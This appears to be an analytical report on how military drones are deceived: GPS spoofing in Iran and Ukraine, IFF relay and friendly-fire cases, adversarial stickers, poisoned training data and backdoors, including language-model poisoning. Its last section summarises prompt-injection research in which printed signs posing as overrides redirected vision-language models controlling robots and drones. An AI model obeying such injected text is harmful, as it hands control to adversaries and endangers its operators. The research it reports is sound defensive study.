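Six months before the White Sands test, Iran recovered an American RQ-170, a stealth surveillance drone that the CIA was operating from Afghanistan, with only minor damage to its underside. An Iranian engineer told an interviewer that Iran had jammed the drone's communications so that it switched to flying home by GPS alone. Iran then sent it false coordinates, the engineer said, and it landed in Iran as if it were reaching its base.

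American officials blamed a malfunction. Shepard and colleagues called the Iranian claims "highly questionable", because a CIA drone should have been navigating by encrypted military signals, which are extremely hard to imitate. They also reported some experts' suggestion that Iran could have jammed the military signals and spoofed the civil ones, if the drone's designers had programmed it to fall back on civil GPS whenever it lost the military signals.

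Nobody has publicly shown that the RQ-170 had such a fallback. An aircraft this sophisticated would probably also have carried good inertial instruments, which measure its turns and accelerations, and a false route would have had to roughly match their readings. The White Sands test showed that false civil signals can move a drone, which made one step of the Iranian account more believable, but it could not show what the RQ-170's navigation computer did in 2011.

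As with the MQM-170s, the condition of the aircraft does not settle the matter. A navigation log would be much stronger evidence because it could show the computed position diverging from the path the inertial instruments recorded, but neither government has published one.

Iran displayed what it called a copy of the RQ-170 in 2014. In 2018 Israel shot down an Iranian drone that had entered its airspace and said the design was based on the American aircraft. These copies are good evidence that Iran studied the airframe closely, but they aren't evidence of how the RQ-170 came down, because engineers could have copied it whether it was spoofed or malfunctioned.

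### Shaheds over Ukraine in 2024

Ukraine has used the method on a far larger scale. According to the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian defence research group, Ukraine's Pokrova system sends false navigation signals over wide areas, so a Russian drone may keep flying using the wrong coordinates. During an attack on 5 September 2024, some drones reportedly lost their position, while others left Ukrainian airspace towards Russia or Belarus.

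On the night of 1–2 December 2024, Russia launched 110 Shaheds and decoys. Ukraine shot down 52 and listed 50, or 45 per cent, as "lost", as Vakulina reported in *Lost and spoofed*. Lost drones had neither been shot down nor reached their targets. On 2 October, 23 of 105 drones, or 22 per cent, were lost. Litnarovych's *Ukraine Uses Electronic Warfare to Force Shahed Drones to Deviate* gives 22 per cent as a figure for October, but the figure covers only the night of 2 October. Two nights cannot establish a trend, although the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, also found that losses had risen markedly between October and November.

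A "lost" drone may have been diverted, but it may also have crashed after an engine failure, run out of fuel or drifted off course because jamming had blocked its satellite signals. To count diversions, investigators would need to know what signals each drone had received, and Ukraine published no such count.

The Belarusian Hajun Project, an independent monitoring group, counted 9 drones entering Belarus in July 2024, 12 in August, 27 in September, 49 in October and 151 in November, of which 148 were Shaheds. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that Russia launched more than 2,500 Shahed-type drones in November, so the entries into Belarus that month came to roughly 6 per cent of the total. The real number may have been higher, since the Belarusian authorities detained a man whose security camera had recorded a crash. However, a border crossing alone does not prove that a drone was spoofed.

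Even so, spoofing probably caused many of the crossings. Belarus scrambled jets, which suggests that it was not expecting the drones. The direction of the crossings is also consistent with spoofing. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, told Vakulina that Ukraine pulls the drones off course gradually instead of turning them straight around. A drone approaching Kyiv from the north-east needs a smaller change of course to reach Belarus than to return to Russia.

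The accounts from 2024 describe drones leaving Ukraine, not hitting Russian troops. Ukraine benefited from keeping the drones away from their targets, but it did not gain the use of them as weapons.

### How well spoofing works in 2026

Russia responded with better antennas. An ordinary antenna receives signals from all directions. Russia's Kometa antenna has several receiving elements, and a signal reaches each at a slightly different moment. The electronics shift and combine what the elements receive, which can cancel signals from a particular direction, such as from a jammer on the ground, while keeping those from satellites overhead. As a rule, an antenna with *n* elements can cancel interference from up to *n* − 1 directions.

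Russian drones carried antennas with 16 elements in 2025, and in the autumn of 2026 Ukrainian specialists began finding antennas with 32. Presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov said Ukraine used to need 16 sources of interference around a Shahed and now needs twice as many, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Presidential adviser*. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a similar estimate from intelligence officials and experts. Beskrestnov added that Russia can add elements to an antenna more easily than Ukraine can add jamming sites.

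The new antenna may be less of an advance than its 32 elements suggest. TechRadar's *Russia finds a devastatingly simple way* reports that it combines two groups of 16 for different satellite frequencies. If so, it cannot cancel many more sources of interference on either frequency than before, but Ukraine has to interfere with both. The commander of Night Watch, a Ukrainian electronic-warfare unit, has studied one of the antennas and says a pair of systems can jam it.

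More drones were already getting through before the larger antenna appeared. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, calculates that the share of Shahed-type drones, including decoys, that hit something rose from 3.4 per cent in January 2025 to 17.3 per cent in December. He attributes the rise to the 16-element antennas, to attacks closer to the front or border, which shorten the flight, and to cameras with modems that let operators steer around defences. His figures do not show how much each contributed.

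Night Watch's main system is Lima, which jams and spoofs. Its maker, Cascade Systems, says Lima disrupted 20,500 Shaheds in 18 months and diverted dozens of missiles, according to Lrytas' *Ukraina rado pigų būdą numušinėti Rusijos dronus* (2026). That would be about 1,140 drones a month, a quarter of Russia's average monthly launches in 2025 by Anokhin's count. But "disrupted" covers everything from a lost signal to a crash in a field, and the figures come from the company itself.

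Improved Russian antennas had made earlier versions of Lima less effective, so its developers built a new one called Lima Quant. Fakti.bg's *Ukraine uses electronic warfare against Russian ballistic missiles* reports the unit's claim that in early 2026 Lima diverted two ballistic missiles from a government building in Kyiv into the Dnieper. Ukrainian and Western air-defence experts think such systems can thwart missile attacks but do not consider them a replacement for Patriot interceptors.

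Official totals don't show how many drones Ukraine still diverts. Ukraine stopped about 83 per cent of more than 1,900 Russian drones between 22 and 28 November 2026, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*, but that figure combines drones shot down with drones suppressed electronically. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, reported that interceptor drones accounted for around a third of all interceptions in February.

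Nearly 60 per cent of the drones in that November week were jet-powered, and Ukraine stopped 77 per cent of these, compared with 91 per cent of the rest. Speed makes a drone harder to shoot down and leaves less time for a false position to take effect. A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 33 minutes to cross 100 kilometres of false signals, and if they push it sideways at 2 metres a second, it ends up 4 kilometres off course. A jet drone flying at 500 kilometres an hour crosses in 12 minutes and, with the same sideways push, ends up only 1.4 kilometres off course.

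Ukraine can probably still divert some drones by spoofing, especially those with older antennas, but the public evidence does not show what percentage. In *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (December 2025), Axe inferred from videos around Odesa that false height data had caused some Shaheds to settle gently on land or water. Fly Group Ukraine, which sells a network of spoofing devices, says they can steer drones away from cities without the autopilot detecting it. But Beskrestnov said in December 2026 that electronic warfare could not redirect the drones attacking Kyiv. His remark deserves more weight as a description of those attacks, because he was admitting a weakness while Fly Group is promoting a product.

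The analyst Thomas Withington said in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained*, "Any advantage you get is temporary." A Ukrainian officer in the same article said his unit can lose the ability to bring down a type of drone overnight, after a change in the drone's software or hardware. The unit can also misdirect some drones without falsifying their position. When jamming makes a drone turn back towards where it last had a signal, the unit stops jamming until the drone comes forward again, and repeats this until the drone runs out of fuel.

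### Why diversion is weaker than takeover

An attacker who takes over a drone can cancel its mission, but a diverted drone keeps navigating toward its original target. Where it arrives depends on that target and on the error in its estimated position. To bring it down in a chosen field, whoever is diverting it needs to know the error it will have at the end of the flight and the coordinates its owner entered, which a defender in Kyiv seldom knows.

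The attacker also has to maintain the error, because a drone that flies out of range and receives genuine signals again can compute its real position and turn back towards its target. Good coverage therefore requires many transmitters. Cascade Systems estimates that a large city needs 30 to 100 Limas, at about €58,000 each. The total of around €5 million is roughly the price of one Patriot air-defence missile.

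Spoofing diverts a drone but leaves its warhead working. According to Lrytas, a drone that reaches the ground intact usually does more damage there than the debris of one destroyed in the air. Spoofing is most useful when the target is surrounded by empty fields or when a small miss is enough to spare it. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's ground forces, said that a glide bomb that misses by 20 metres may leave its target standing.

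False signals also reach every other receiver in the area. Ukrainians' phones have shown them in Russia or Belarus, and the Lima system sometimes interferes with Ukraine's own drones. Some of its signals have indicated a position in Peru, which is too far away to steer a drone gradually in a useful direction. A navigation computer that checks for impossible jumps would reject the position and continue on its other instruments, so the signal would work more like jamming.

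A diverted weapon can hit its owner's forces if they happen to be where the false position sends it. It can also reach countries outside the war, as Ukrainian drones did in the Baltic states and Finland.

### What the defences cost

Encryption makes false signals hard to produce. A military receiver uses secret codes to recognise the satellites, and an attacker without the keys cannot generate new signals that it will accept. But the army has to distribute those keys and protect them in aircraft that may be captured, which is awkward for a cheap drone designed to fly once. Encrypted signals can also still be jammed, and if the receiver then falls back on civil GPS, it loses the protection of encryption during the attack. An attacker may also be able to record genuine signals and rebroadcast them late, which changes their travel time without breaking the code.

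Authentication can be added to civil satellite signals, but a receiver may have to wait to verify them. The proposals that Shepard and colleagues described in 2012 would have checked each satellite's signal only once every five minutes. In that time, a drone misled by 2 metres a second would drift 600 metres. Europe's Galileo satellites began offering an authentication service to civil users in 2025. It verifies the data in the signal, but a delayed copy of genuine data can still mislead a receiver.

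Directional antennas work with existing satellites and need no secret keys. Adding elements makes them larger, more complex and more expensive, according to The Insider's *New anti-jamming antenna on Russian Geran-4 drone resembles design by Chinese company*. Russia has ordered more than 100,000 Kometa modules and depends on foreign parts for them. Ukrainian military intelligence identified 37 foreign-made components and said sanctions were causing supply problems.

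These antennas are also better at stopping jamming than at stopping careful spoofing. Many detect interference by its strength, so they may miss a false signal that is only slightly stronger than the real one. A more capable antenna can instead compare the directions signals come from, because genuine signals come from all over the sky while those from a single spoofer come from one place. This takes more processing, and an attacker with several transmitters can make the comparison harder.

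Nobody can spoof an inertial navigation system by radio, but its errors grow with distance. Russian long-range weapons that lose satellite navigation can drift by about 2 kilometres for every 100 kilometres flown, Lrytas reports. That may be accurate enough to hit a city but not a particular transformer. More precise instruments drift less, but they are more expensive.

Inertial instruments can also expose spoofing if the drone compares their position estimate with the satellite position. Cheap instruments drift, however, which makes slow spoofing hard to detect. If a drone flies at 50 metres a second and its inertial estimate drifts by 2 kilometres for every 100 kilometres flown, the error grows by an average of 1 metre a second. A spoofer who shifts the computed position at that rate can stay within the instruments' normal error and still move the drone 1.8 kilometres off course in half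 an hour. If the software routinely uses satellite positions to correct the inertial system, the false signals may also corrupt the inertial estimate, making the spoofing even harder to detect.

Visual navigation corrects inertial drift. Russia has put it on some Geran drones, using imagery from Google's maps, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Russia equips Geran attack drones with image-based navigation using Google map imagery*. Ukrainian intelligence found one such system, Susanin, on a recent jet-powered Geran-4. A drone with visual navigation can ignore false satellite signals. But bad weather, changed terrain, open water or a large uniform field can leave the camera with little to match against its stored images, and the drone then relies on its inertial system until it finds a landmark. The stored images also show where the owner planned to send the drone, and the enemy can read them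 after a crash unless the owner has encrypted them.

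## How machines are recognised as friend or foe

Even a drone that navigates perfectly can be shot down by its own side. If it picks targets by camera, it also has to tell friendly vehicles from hostile ones. Armies handle the first problem mainly with identification friend or foe (IFF) systems and the second with image-recognition software. An adversary can interfere with either, and both sometimes fail without interference.

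### Question and answer

An IFF interrogator, usually attached to a radar, sends a coded challenge towards an unknown craft, and a transponder on the craft replies. In the modern design, the challenge contains a random number, which the transponder encrypts with a secret key that friendly forces share. The interrogator does the same calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. An enemy who records the exchange cannot reuse the reply, because the next challenge contains a different number.

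A correct reply is good evidence that a craft is friendly. Silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the craft may have a broken transponder, belong to an ally with different equipment, or be a light civil aircraft that carries no transponder. Operators are supposed to treat a silent craft as unknown and look for other evidence, such as its speed, its route or a visual check.

### From wartime transponders to Mode 5

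Air forces needed identification friend or foe (IFF) because early radar showed every aircraft as the same blip. The first British transponders, which came into use around 1940, amplified the radar pulse and sent it back, so a friendly aircraft produced a longer blip. These transponders replied to any suitable signal, whoever sent it. A transponder's reply is also much stronger than a radar echo, so a receiver can pick it up from farther away.

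During the Second World War, both sides used the enemy's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders to locate its aircraft. In January 1944, decrypted messages revealed that the Germans were triggering the transponders of British and American bombers and plotting them at twice the normal radar range, according to Ross Anderson's *Protocols* (2020), a chapter of his textbook on security engineering. The British fitted Mosquito aircraft with a device that triggered German transponders and led the crew to them. Some experts wanted to give up IFF because a single pilot who left the transponder on over enemy territory could expose a whole formation.

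Later systems removed these weaknesses one at a time.

| System | What changed | Weakness removed | Weakness left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark X, early 1950s | The reply could carry a four-digit code. | A bare reply no longer had to pass as friendly. | Any correctly formed challenge still triggered a reply, and an eavesdropper could copy the code. |
| Mark XII, Mode 4 | The interrogator encrypts its challenges, the transponder checks them before replying, and the delay before the reply varies. | An enemy without the key cannot invent a challenge that triggers a reply, and has more trouble locating the aircraft from its replies. | An enemy can record a valid challenge and send it again. |
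| Mark XIIA, Mode 5 | Newer encryption ties each exchange to the time of day. | A recorded challenge soon stops working. | Anyone with the current key can still answer correctly. |

American aircraft used the Mark X weakness to trigger the transponders of North Vietnamese fighters. Mode 4 made this much harder. Anderson notes that its challenges are 32 bits long and that an interrogator typically sends 250 different ones a second. Most NATO countries began moving to Mode 5 around 2016 but kept Mode 4 longer than planned because of trouble with key distribution and older equipment. Units that still accept Mode 4 replies also keep its weaknesses.

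### Relaying a genuine answer

An enemy can sometimes obtain a correct reply without breaking the encryption or stealing a key. The enemy craft receives a challenge and passes it by radio to a transmitter near a friendly aircraft. The friendly aircraft's transponder answers, and the enemy sends that answer back to the interrogator. Thieves steal cars in the same way, by relaying signals between the car and a key inside the owner's house.

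Anderson's well-known example is the "MIG-in-the-middle". In the late 1980s South Africa was fighting Angolan and Cuban forces in southern Angola and northern Namibia. As Anderson heard the story from a South African air force officer, Cuban MiG fighters waited near the border until South African bombers were attacking a target in Angola. The MiGs then flew into South African airspace and relayed the air defences' challenges to Angolan batteries, which transmitted them to the bombers. The bombers' replies went back along the same path, so the MiGs got through and bombed a camp.

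After Anderson published this, a former officer of South Africa's communications security agency disputed it. He said the country's IFF did not yet use cryptography and that crews always switched it off over enemy territory. If he was right, the bombers would not have answered. Others told Anderson that similar tricks had mattered in Korea, Vietnam and the Middle East, but he gives no details. The story explains a relay well, but it rests on one unnamed officer's account.

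Modern interrogators make relaying harder by measuring how long the reply takes. If an intruder is 50 kilometres from the radar, a direct exchange covers 100 kilometres and takes about 0.33 milliseconds at the speed of light, ignoring the transponder's known processing delay. If the intruder relays the challenge to a bomber 200 kilometres farther away, the signals travel another 400 kilometres and the exchange takes 1.67 milliseconds. The reply then seems to come from 250 kilometres away, while the radar echo shows a craft at 50. The intruder can't remove the extra delay, because no signal travels faster than light.

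The check works less well when the friendly craft is close to the intruder. If they are one kilometre apart, the relay shifts the apparent distance by only about a kilometre, and both craft may be inside the interrogator's beam. An enemy drone following a returning friendly one would have this advantage, but its relay equipment would still need to be fast enough not to add a noticeable delay.

Fighters that carry both an interrogator and a transponder can be deceived in another way. When one challenges an enemy bomber, the bomber can relay the challenge to the fighter's wingman and send back the wingman's answer. Anderson's remedy is to include the answering aircraft's identity in the encrypted reply, so the fighter can tell that the answer came from its wingman.

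### What a correct answer proves

Anderson calculates that an answer arriving within 20 milliseconds proves that someone with the key is within about 2,000 miles. To conclude that the craft is friendly, the interrogator's crew must also assume that only friendly forces hold the key and that their equipment is working properly.

Both assumptions can fail. An enemy may recover the key from a captured craft, as with the command keys described earlier. An enemy who takes over a drone in flight does not need to extract the key, because the transponder continues to answer as before, regardless of who is giving the drone its orders.

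Forces limit the damage by changing keys often, so a craft captured last week should no longer answer correctly. Some Second World War sets carried explosives and a destruct switch for the same reason. Pilots destroyed so many sets by accident that ground crews secured the switch with a thin wire. Changing keys often does little against a takeover in flight, because the drone still carries that day's key.

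The likelihood that a silent contact is hostile also depends on how many contacts are hostile overall. Suppose an air-defence unit sees 10,000 contacts, of which 100 (1 per cent) are hostile. No enemy can answer, and 98 per cent of the 9,900 friends do. The silent contacts are then the other 198 friends and all 100 enemies, so the probability that a silent contact is hostile is 100 ÷ 298, or about 34 per cent. A gunner who fired at every silent contact would hit about two friends for each enemy.

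In general, if *h* is the hostile share of contacts, *a* the share of friends that answer and *k* the share of enemies that answer, then:

P(hostile | silent) = h(1 − k) ÷ [h(1 − k) + (1 − h)(1 − a)]

P(hostile | answers) = hk ÷ [hk + (1 − h)a]

| Enemies that hold valid keys | Chance that a silent contact is hostile | Chance that an answering contact is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34% | 0% |
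| Half | 20% | 0.5% |
| All | 0% | 1.02% |

Once every enemy craft has the keys, a correct answer is almost useless for telling friend from foe. In this example, the chance that a contact is hostile is 1 per cent before the challenge and 1.02 per cent after a correct answer. It rises slightly because the enemies answer more reliably than the friends, whose transponders sometimes fail. Only friends now stay silent, so a unit that still fires on silent contacts will attack only its own side.

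### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American and allied Patriot batteries faced far more friendly aircraft than enemy missiles. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and the batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon. If aircraft had failed to answer identification queries on 2 per cent of those sorties, there would have been 820 silent friendly flights and nine missiles, so only about 1 per cent of silent contacts would have been hostile. Patriot software classified contacts by how they were flying as well as by whether they answered.

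That additional check failed on the night of 22 March 2003, when a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed its two crew. The battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The battery sent a challenge and got no reply. The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew therefore had no reason to follow the procedure for returning without IFF.

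The battery could also have recognised the Tornado by Mode 1, an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used. Nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes into this battery, possibly because its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States. The Tornado's descent also fitted the software's definition of an anti-radiation missile, which was very broad because the programmers had based it on missiles from around the world instead of on what Iraq had. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and had learned in training to trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

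The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-education website, concludes that automatic systems work within the parameters people give them. In this case, careless parameters were enough to make a weapon attack an ally. Someone could have caused the same attack deliberately by widening those parameters.

The Register (2004) reported that two Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the system had mistaken the aircraft for a ballistic missile. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements in the war, which is consistent with two mistaken engagements and nine against missiles. In a third incident, the crew of an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery they believed was the enemy's.

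The Defense Science Board wrote that Mode 4 "performed very poorly" and that exercises had shown this many times. Its members were puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it. They also recommended more operator control over the Patriot, which the Army had designed to work largely automatically against heavy missile attacks.

### Tower 22

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, a small American base in Jordan, killing three soldiers and wounding more than 70. According to The New York Times' *Mix-Up preceded deadly drone strike in Jordan, U.S. officials say*, two unnamed officials said the next day that troops there had not immediately engaged the drone because they mistook it for an American surveillance drone returning at the same time. Within about a week, an initial military assessment had cast doubt on this account. It found that US forces had probably not detected the drone at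 all, perhaps because it flew low, according to a Washington Post report carried by UAS Vision.

The Army's full investigation produced a third account. The Washington Post (2025) obtained a heavily redacted copy of the report, which is more than 4,500 pages long. At 5:30 a.m., the night crew was watching an American drone finish its flight. A minute later the display showed an unknown object approaching from the south, but the crew and the base's surveillance camera were following the friendly drone as it came in to land. The explosion came about four minutes after the object appeared.

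Investigators blamed the crew's "failure to interrogate or assess the unidentified aircraft". Crew members said they had not seen a drone on their screens, only two objects that they took for birds or considered too far away to matter. On this evidence, nobody identified the attacking drone, so nobody mistook it for a friendly one. The militants may have timed their attack for the landing, when they could expect people at the base to be looking elsewhere. To do that, they would have needed to know the base's routine, but they would not have needed a false signal or a stolen key.

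If the crew had identified the drone correctly, they could have warned people, who would have had a few minutes to reach the bunkers. The crew still could not have shot it down, because the base had only electronic-warfare equipment. Army headquarters for the region had refused the base's request for a system that could destroy drones.

### From the Red Sea to the Iran war

IFF can also fail at the interrogator's end. On 22 December 2024 the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy fighters returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. The crew of one jet ejected before a missile struck it, and a second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reported that the ship's IFF had been failing intermittently and that the sailors on watch did not know it was down. Air Force Times' *Five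 minutes of chaos* (2025) reported that they believed all friendly aircraft had landed and that the ship's system listed the two jets as "unknown".

The Navy found related IFF problems on other warships and spent more than $55 million correcting faults in their Aegis weapon systems. Its investigators still concluded that the captain was wrong to fire, given the information available. A published summary by U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributes the shootdown to a lack of joint training, cohesion and firm support from the captain's team. During the attack somebody called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us," but a drone has nobody on board to make such a call.

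The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has produced two established cases. On 2 March, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait, according to the US Central Command statement *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). All six crew members survived. Congressional Research Service data also list the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses, according to Valduga (2026), in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*.

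The reason for the mistake is less certain. *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that people familiar with the incident suspected at least one Kuwaiti F/A-18 of shooting down the F-15Es, and that it was unclear whether the US jets had their IFF switched on. A former US fighter pilot told the magazine that even an aircraft without a working transponder should not have been attacked unless it showed hostile intent.

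The other case is the loss of an American F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (Slayton, 2026) reports Central Command's preliminary finding that the pilot ejected because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". It is unclear whether anything hit the aircraft, and the full investigation continues. Before that finding, an unnamed official said that near misses of this kind were common in the strait. *Intercepts Show Iranians Confused Over Who Downed US F-16* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that American pilots have to fly close to Iranian drones and missiles to intercept them, which makes it "hard to tell what's what".

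There is no public evidence that an adversary relayed a signal, stole a key or altered software in any of these incidents. They were mistakes, and the weapons remained under their own side's control. But they show how a real deception might go unnoticed, because investigators would first suspect a broken transponder or a tired crew.

### How camera software defines the enemy

A drone that attacks ground vehicles usually cannot use IFF to identify them, since most carry no transponder. If it picks its own targets, it has to rely on its camera.

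When the drone patrolling the river finds an object in an image, its software gives the object a score for each class it can recognise, such as 0.83 for "enemy armoured vehicle", 0.09 for "own armoured vehicle" and 0.08 for "lorry". It then checks whether the highest-scoring class is on its target list and whether the score is above a threshold, say 0.80. If both are true, the drone treats the object as an enemy and can attack it.

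Recognition software sorts vehicles into classes learned from images that people have labelled, and these classes describe appearance, not allegiance. This is a serious problem in Ukraine, where both armies use Soviet-designed tanks and each has captured vehicles from the other, so the shape of a T-72 tank does not show which army is using it. The software has to use painted markings or the vehicle's location, or leave the decision to a person.

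The threshold affects how many mistakes the drone makes. Suppose it passes 100 enemy vehicles and 1,000 friendly ones. With a strict threshold, it might select 60 enemy vehicles and 5 friendly ones, so about 8 per cent of its targets would be friendly. With a looser threshold, it might select 90 enemy vehicles and 50 friendly ones, so about 36 per cent would be friendly. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how much harm somebody could do by changing the threshold, without altering the AI model.

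### Reversing the definition

Changing what the camera sees requires the least access. Kevin Eykholt and colleagues showed in 2018 that a few black and white stickers could make a road-sign classifier misclassify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign in about 85 per cent of video frames filmed from a moving car. They designed the stickers using full access to the classifier. An enemy who recovers a drone's model from an unencrypted computer could have the same advantage. However, smoke, mud, distance and viewing angle would make the pattern less reliable, and it might not work on a newly trained model.

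It is also easier to hide a vehicle than to turn a drone on its owner. An enemy can protect its own tanks by putting a misleading pattern on them or painting them with the other side's markings, though the law limits the use of enemy markings. To make the drone attack its own army, the enemy would have to change the appearance of that army's vehicles, or find a pattern that makes them look hostile and place it close to them.

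Most of the battlefield evidence is about hiding equipment. Russia laid car tyres on the wings of parked bombers. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that tyres make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft. Her remark supports the idea behind the tyres, but no public figure exists for how many attacks they defeated.

Poisoned training images could make a model identify friendly vehicles as hostile. An attacker adds pictures of friendly vehicles with a small mark, such as a yellow square, to the training data and labels them as hostile. The model learns to associate the mark with the hostile class but otherwise behaves normally, so it passes a test that contains no marked vehicles. Hidden behaviour that appears only under a chosen condition is called a backdoor. In the 2017 BadNets experiment, Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained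 a road-sign detector that misread more than 90 per cent of stop signs carrying the chosen sticker.

Such an attack may not need many examples. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models of very different sizes. Those models processed text, and the backdoor only made them produce gibberish, so the number does not apply to a drone's image-recognition system. But the finding weakens the assumption that a large training set will dilute a small amount of bad data. An attacker would still have to get poisoned images into an army's training set and ensure that the mark appeared on the right vehicles.

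The simplest way to turn a drone against its own side is to change its target list so that the army's own vehicles are marked as hostile. The drone will then attack them even if its model classifies every image correctly. The code that investigators read on the Zaporizhzhia computers shows that deployed weapons do carry target lists, but an attacker would have to alter one before launch and get past any software authentication.

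No public case shows an adversary using altered images, poisoned data or a changed target list to make a deployed weapon attack its owner's forces. Ordinary errors, such as the false positives that Rob Lee described in Russian drones, are better documented, and they could also hide a deliberate change. A technician can catch a swapped target list by comparing the loaded file with the approved one, but this check will not reveal poisoned training data if the army approved the model after the poisoning.

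## Redirecting the AI on board

The recognition software described so far can mistake a lorry for a tank, but it cannot follow written instructions. A language model might obey a sentence painted on the lorry's side. Language models are AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text to continue the text they receive, and vision-language models also accept images. Engineers have begun using both to plan what robots and drones do. An adversary who can get words into such a model's input, or add examples to its training data, may be able to redirect the robot or drone without forging a radio command or falsifying its position.

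### From a sentence to a flight command

*An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) describes DroneServer, a program that lets language models from different companies fly drones that use MAVLink. The operator types a request in ordinary language, and a control program sends it to the model with descriptions of 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a coordinate. The model replies with a function and its values. The server checks this choice, passes it to the autopilot and returns the result to the model, which then selects the next function until it reports that the mission is complete. The autopilot still keeps the aircraft stable and controls the motors.

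On real quadcopters, models from five companies completed a mission that was new to them in all ten flights. Long missions were harder, and six of nine trials failed when a model supervised a mission lasting about 38 minutes.

These were research aircraft. The computers from Zaporizhzhia held much narrower software, with terrain images and a list of objects to attack. That software cannot follow an order written on a sign, though a misleading pattern may still fool it.

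### Why a model may obey the wrong person

A language model calculates its reply from a single sequence of input. Software builds this sequence by cutting the commander's order, transcribed speech and retrieved documents into short pieces called tokens, and turning camera images into similar pieces. The software can label some pieces as coming from the commander, but the label is only more input. Developers train models to give the commander's messages priority, and this often works, but it is a learned tendency and sometimes fails. An autopilot that requires MAVLink signatures rejects every message with a wrong tag, but a language model has no equivalent check.

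Security researchers call the resulting attack prompt injection. An attacker places text, speech or images in an AI system's input so that the system treats them as instructions. Suppose a vision-language model plans the patrol drone's flight and has been ordered to search part of the north bank. The camera passes over a board on which the enemy has painted a message that the search area has changed. Reading boards is useful, since one might warn of a minefield or identify a hospital. But if the model treats this message as a new order, the drone leaves its assigned area. If the model kept obeying such orders, that would amount to the enemy taking over the drone without any key.

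An attacker can also use sound. In the system that Dorzhiev's *RIPA* (2026) examines, a speech-recognition program transcribes what a robot's microphone picks up, and a language model uses the transcript when setting the robot's speed. Dorzhiev used computer-generated speech and kept the transcript identical across runs, which isolates the model's reaction. The test leaves out wind, distance and engine noise, which would make the attack much harder on a flying drone than on a quiet robot indoors.

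If the model retrieves documents, an adversary can try to redirect it from a distance. An AI planner that looks up map notes or reports from other units may read an instruction that the adversary added to one of them days earlier.

### Experiments with printed signs

Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Robots with a Piece of Paper*, photographed a robot arm's worktable, with plastic fruit and vegetables and three coloured baskets. Every photograph included a printed note on the table. A vision-language model received the operator's command to put a fruit in the blue basket and had to state which object the arm should pick up and where to put it, but the arm never moved. The researchers tested three models with 20 misleading notes and one harmless greeting, in 5,670 trials.

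The misleading notes worked in 27 per cent of trials with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 29 per cent with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5 per cent with Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-32B. Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked, but those presented as a system update, an operator's override or a safety rule worked in 57 to 80 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and Gemini, depending on how the operator had worded the command.

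More detailed commands made the AI easier to redirect. Notes meant to replace the rule for sorting objects never worked when the operator had only named a basket, but when the operator had spelled out the whole rule, they worked in 20 per cent of trials on GPT-4o and 38 per cent on Gemini. Samarakoon and colleagues suggest that an explicit rule gives a false note something to overwrite. Military orders contain many explicit rules, so it would be worth testing whether they have the same effect.

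In 99.9 per cent of the successful attacks, the model's explanation mentioned the note. The models had read the false instruction and followed it. Qwen seldom mentioned the notes, so it may have scored well because it tends to overlook text in the scene. A larger sign might work better on it.

In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put a small robotic vehicle behind another one, where the model driving it should issue a stop command. They searched for wording and colours that misled the model in sample photographs, printed signs with them, and photographed the signs with the vehicle's own camera in different light and positions.

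| Model | Wrongly ordered forward, no sign | Sign on the vehicle in front | Sign beside the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4% | 88% | 93% |
| InternVL | 17% | 54% | 42% |

In one case, GPT-4o's explanation mentioned the obstacle and the danger of a crash, then cited the sign as evidence that moving forward was safe.

The drone tests in the same work took place in simulation. A drone had to choose between a clear roof and one covered in debris. Without a sign, it always landed on the clear roof. When the researchers put up a sign saying the debris-covered roof was safe, the drone landed there in 92 per cent of runs.

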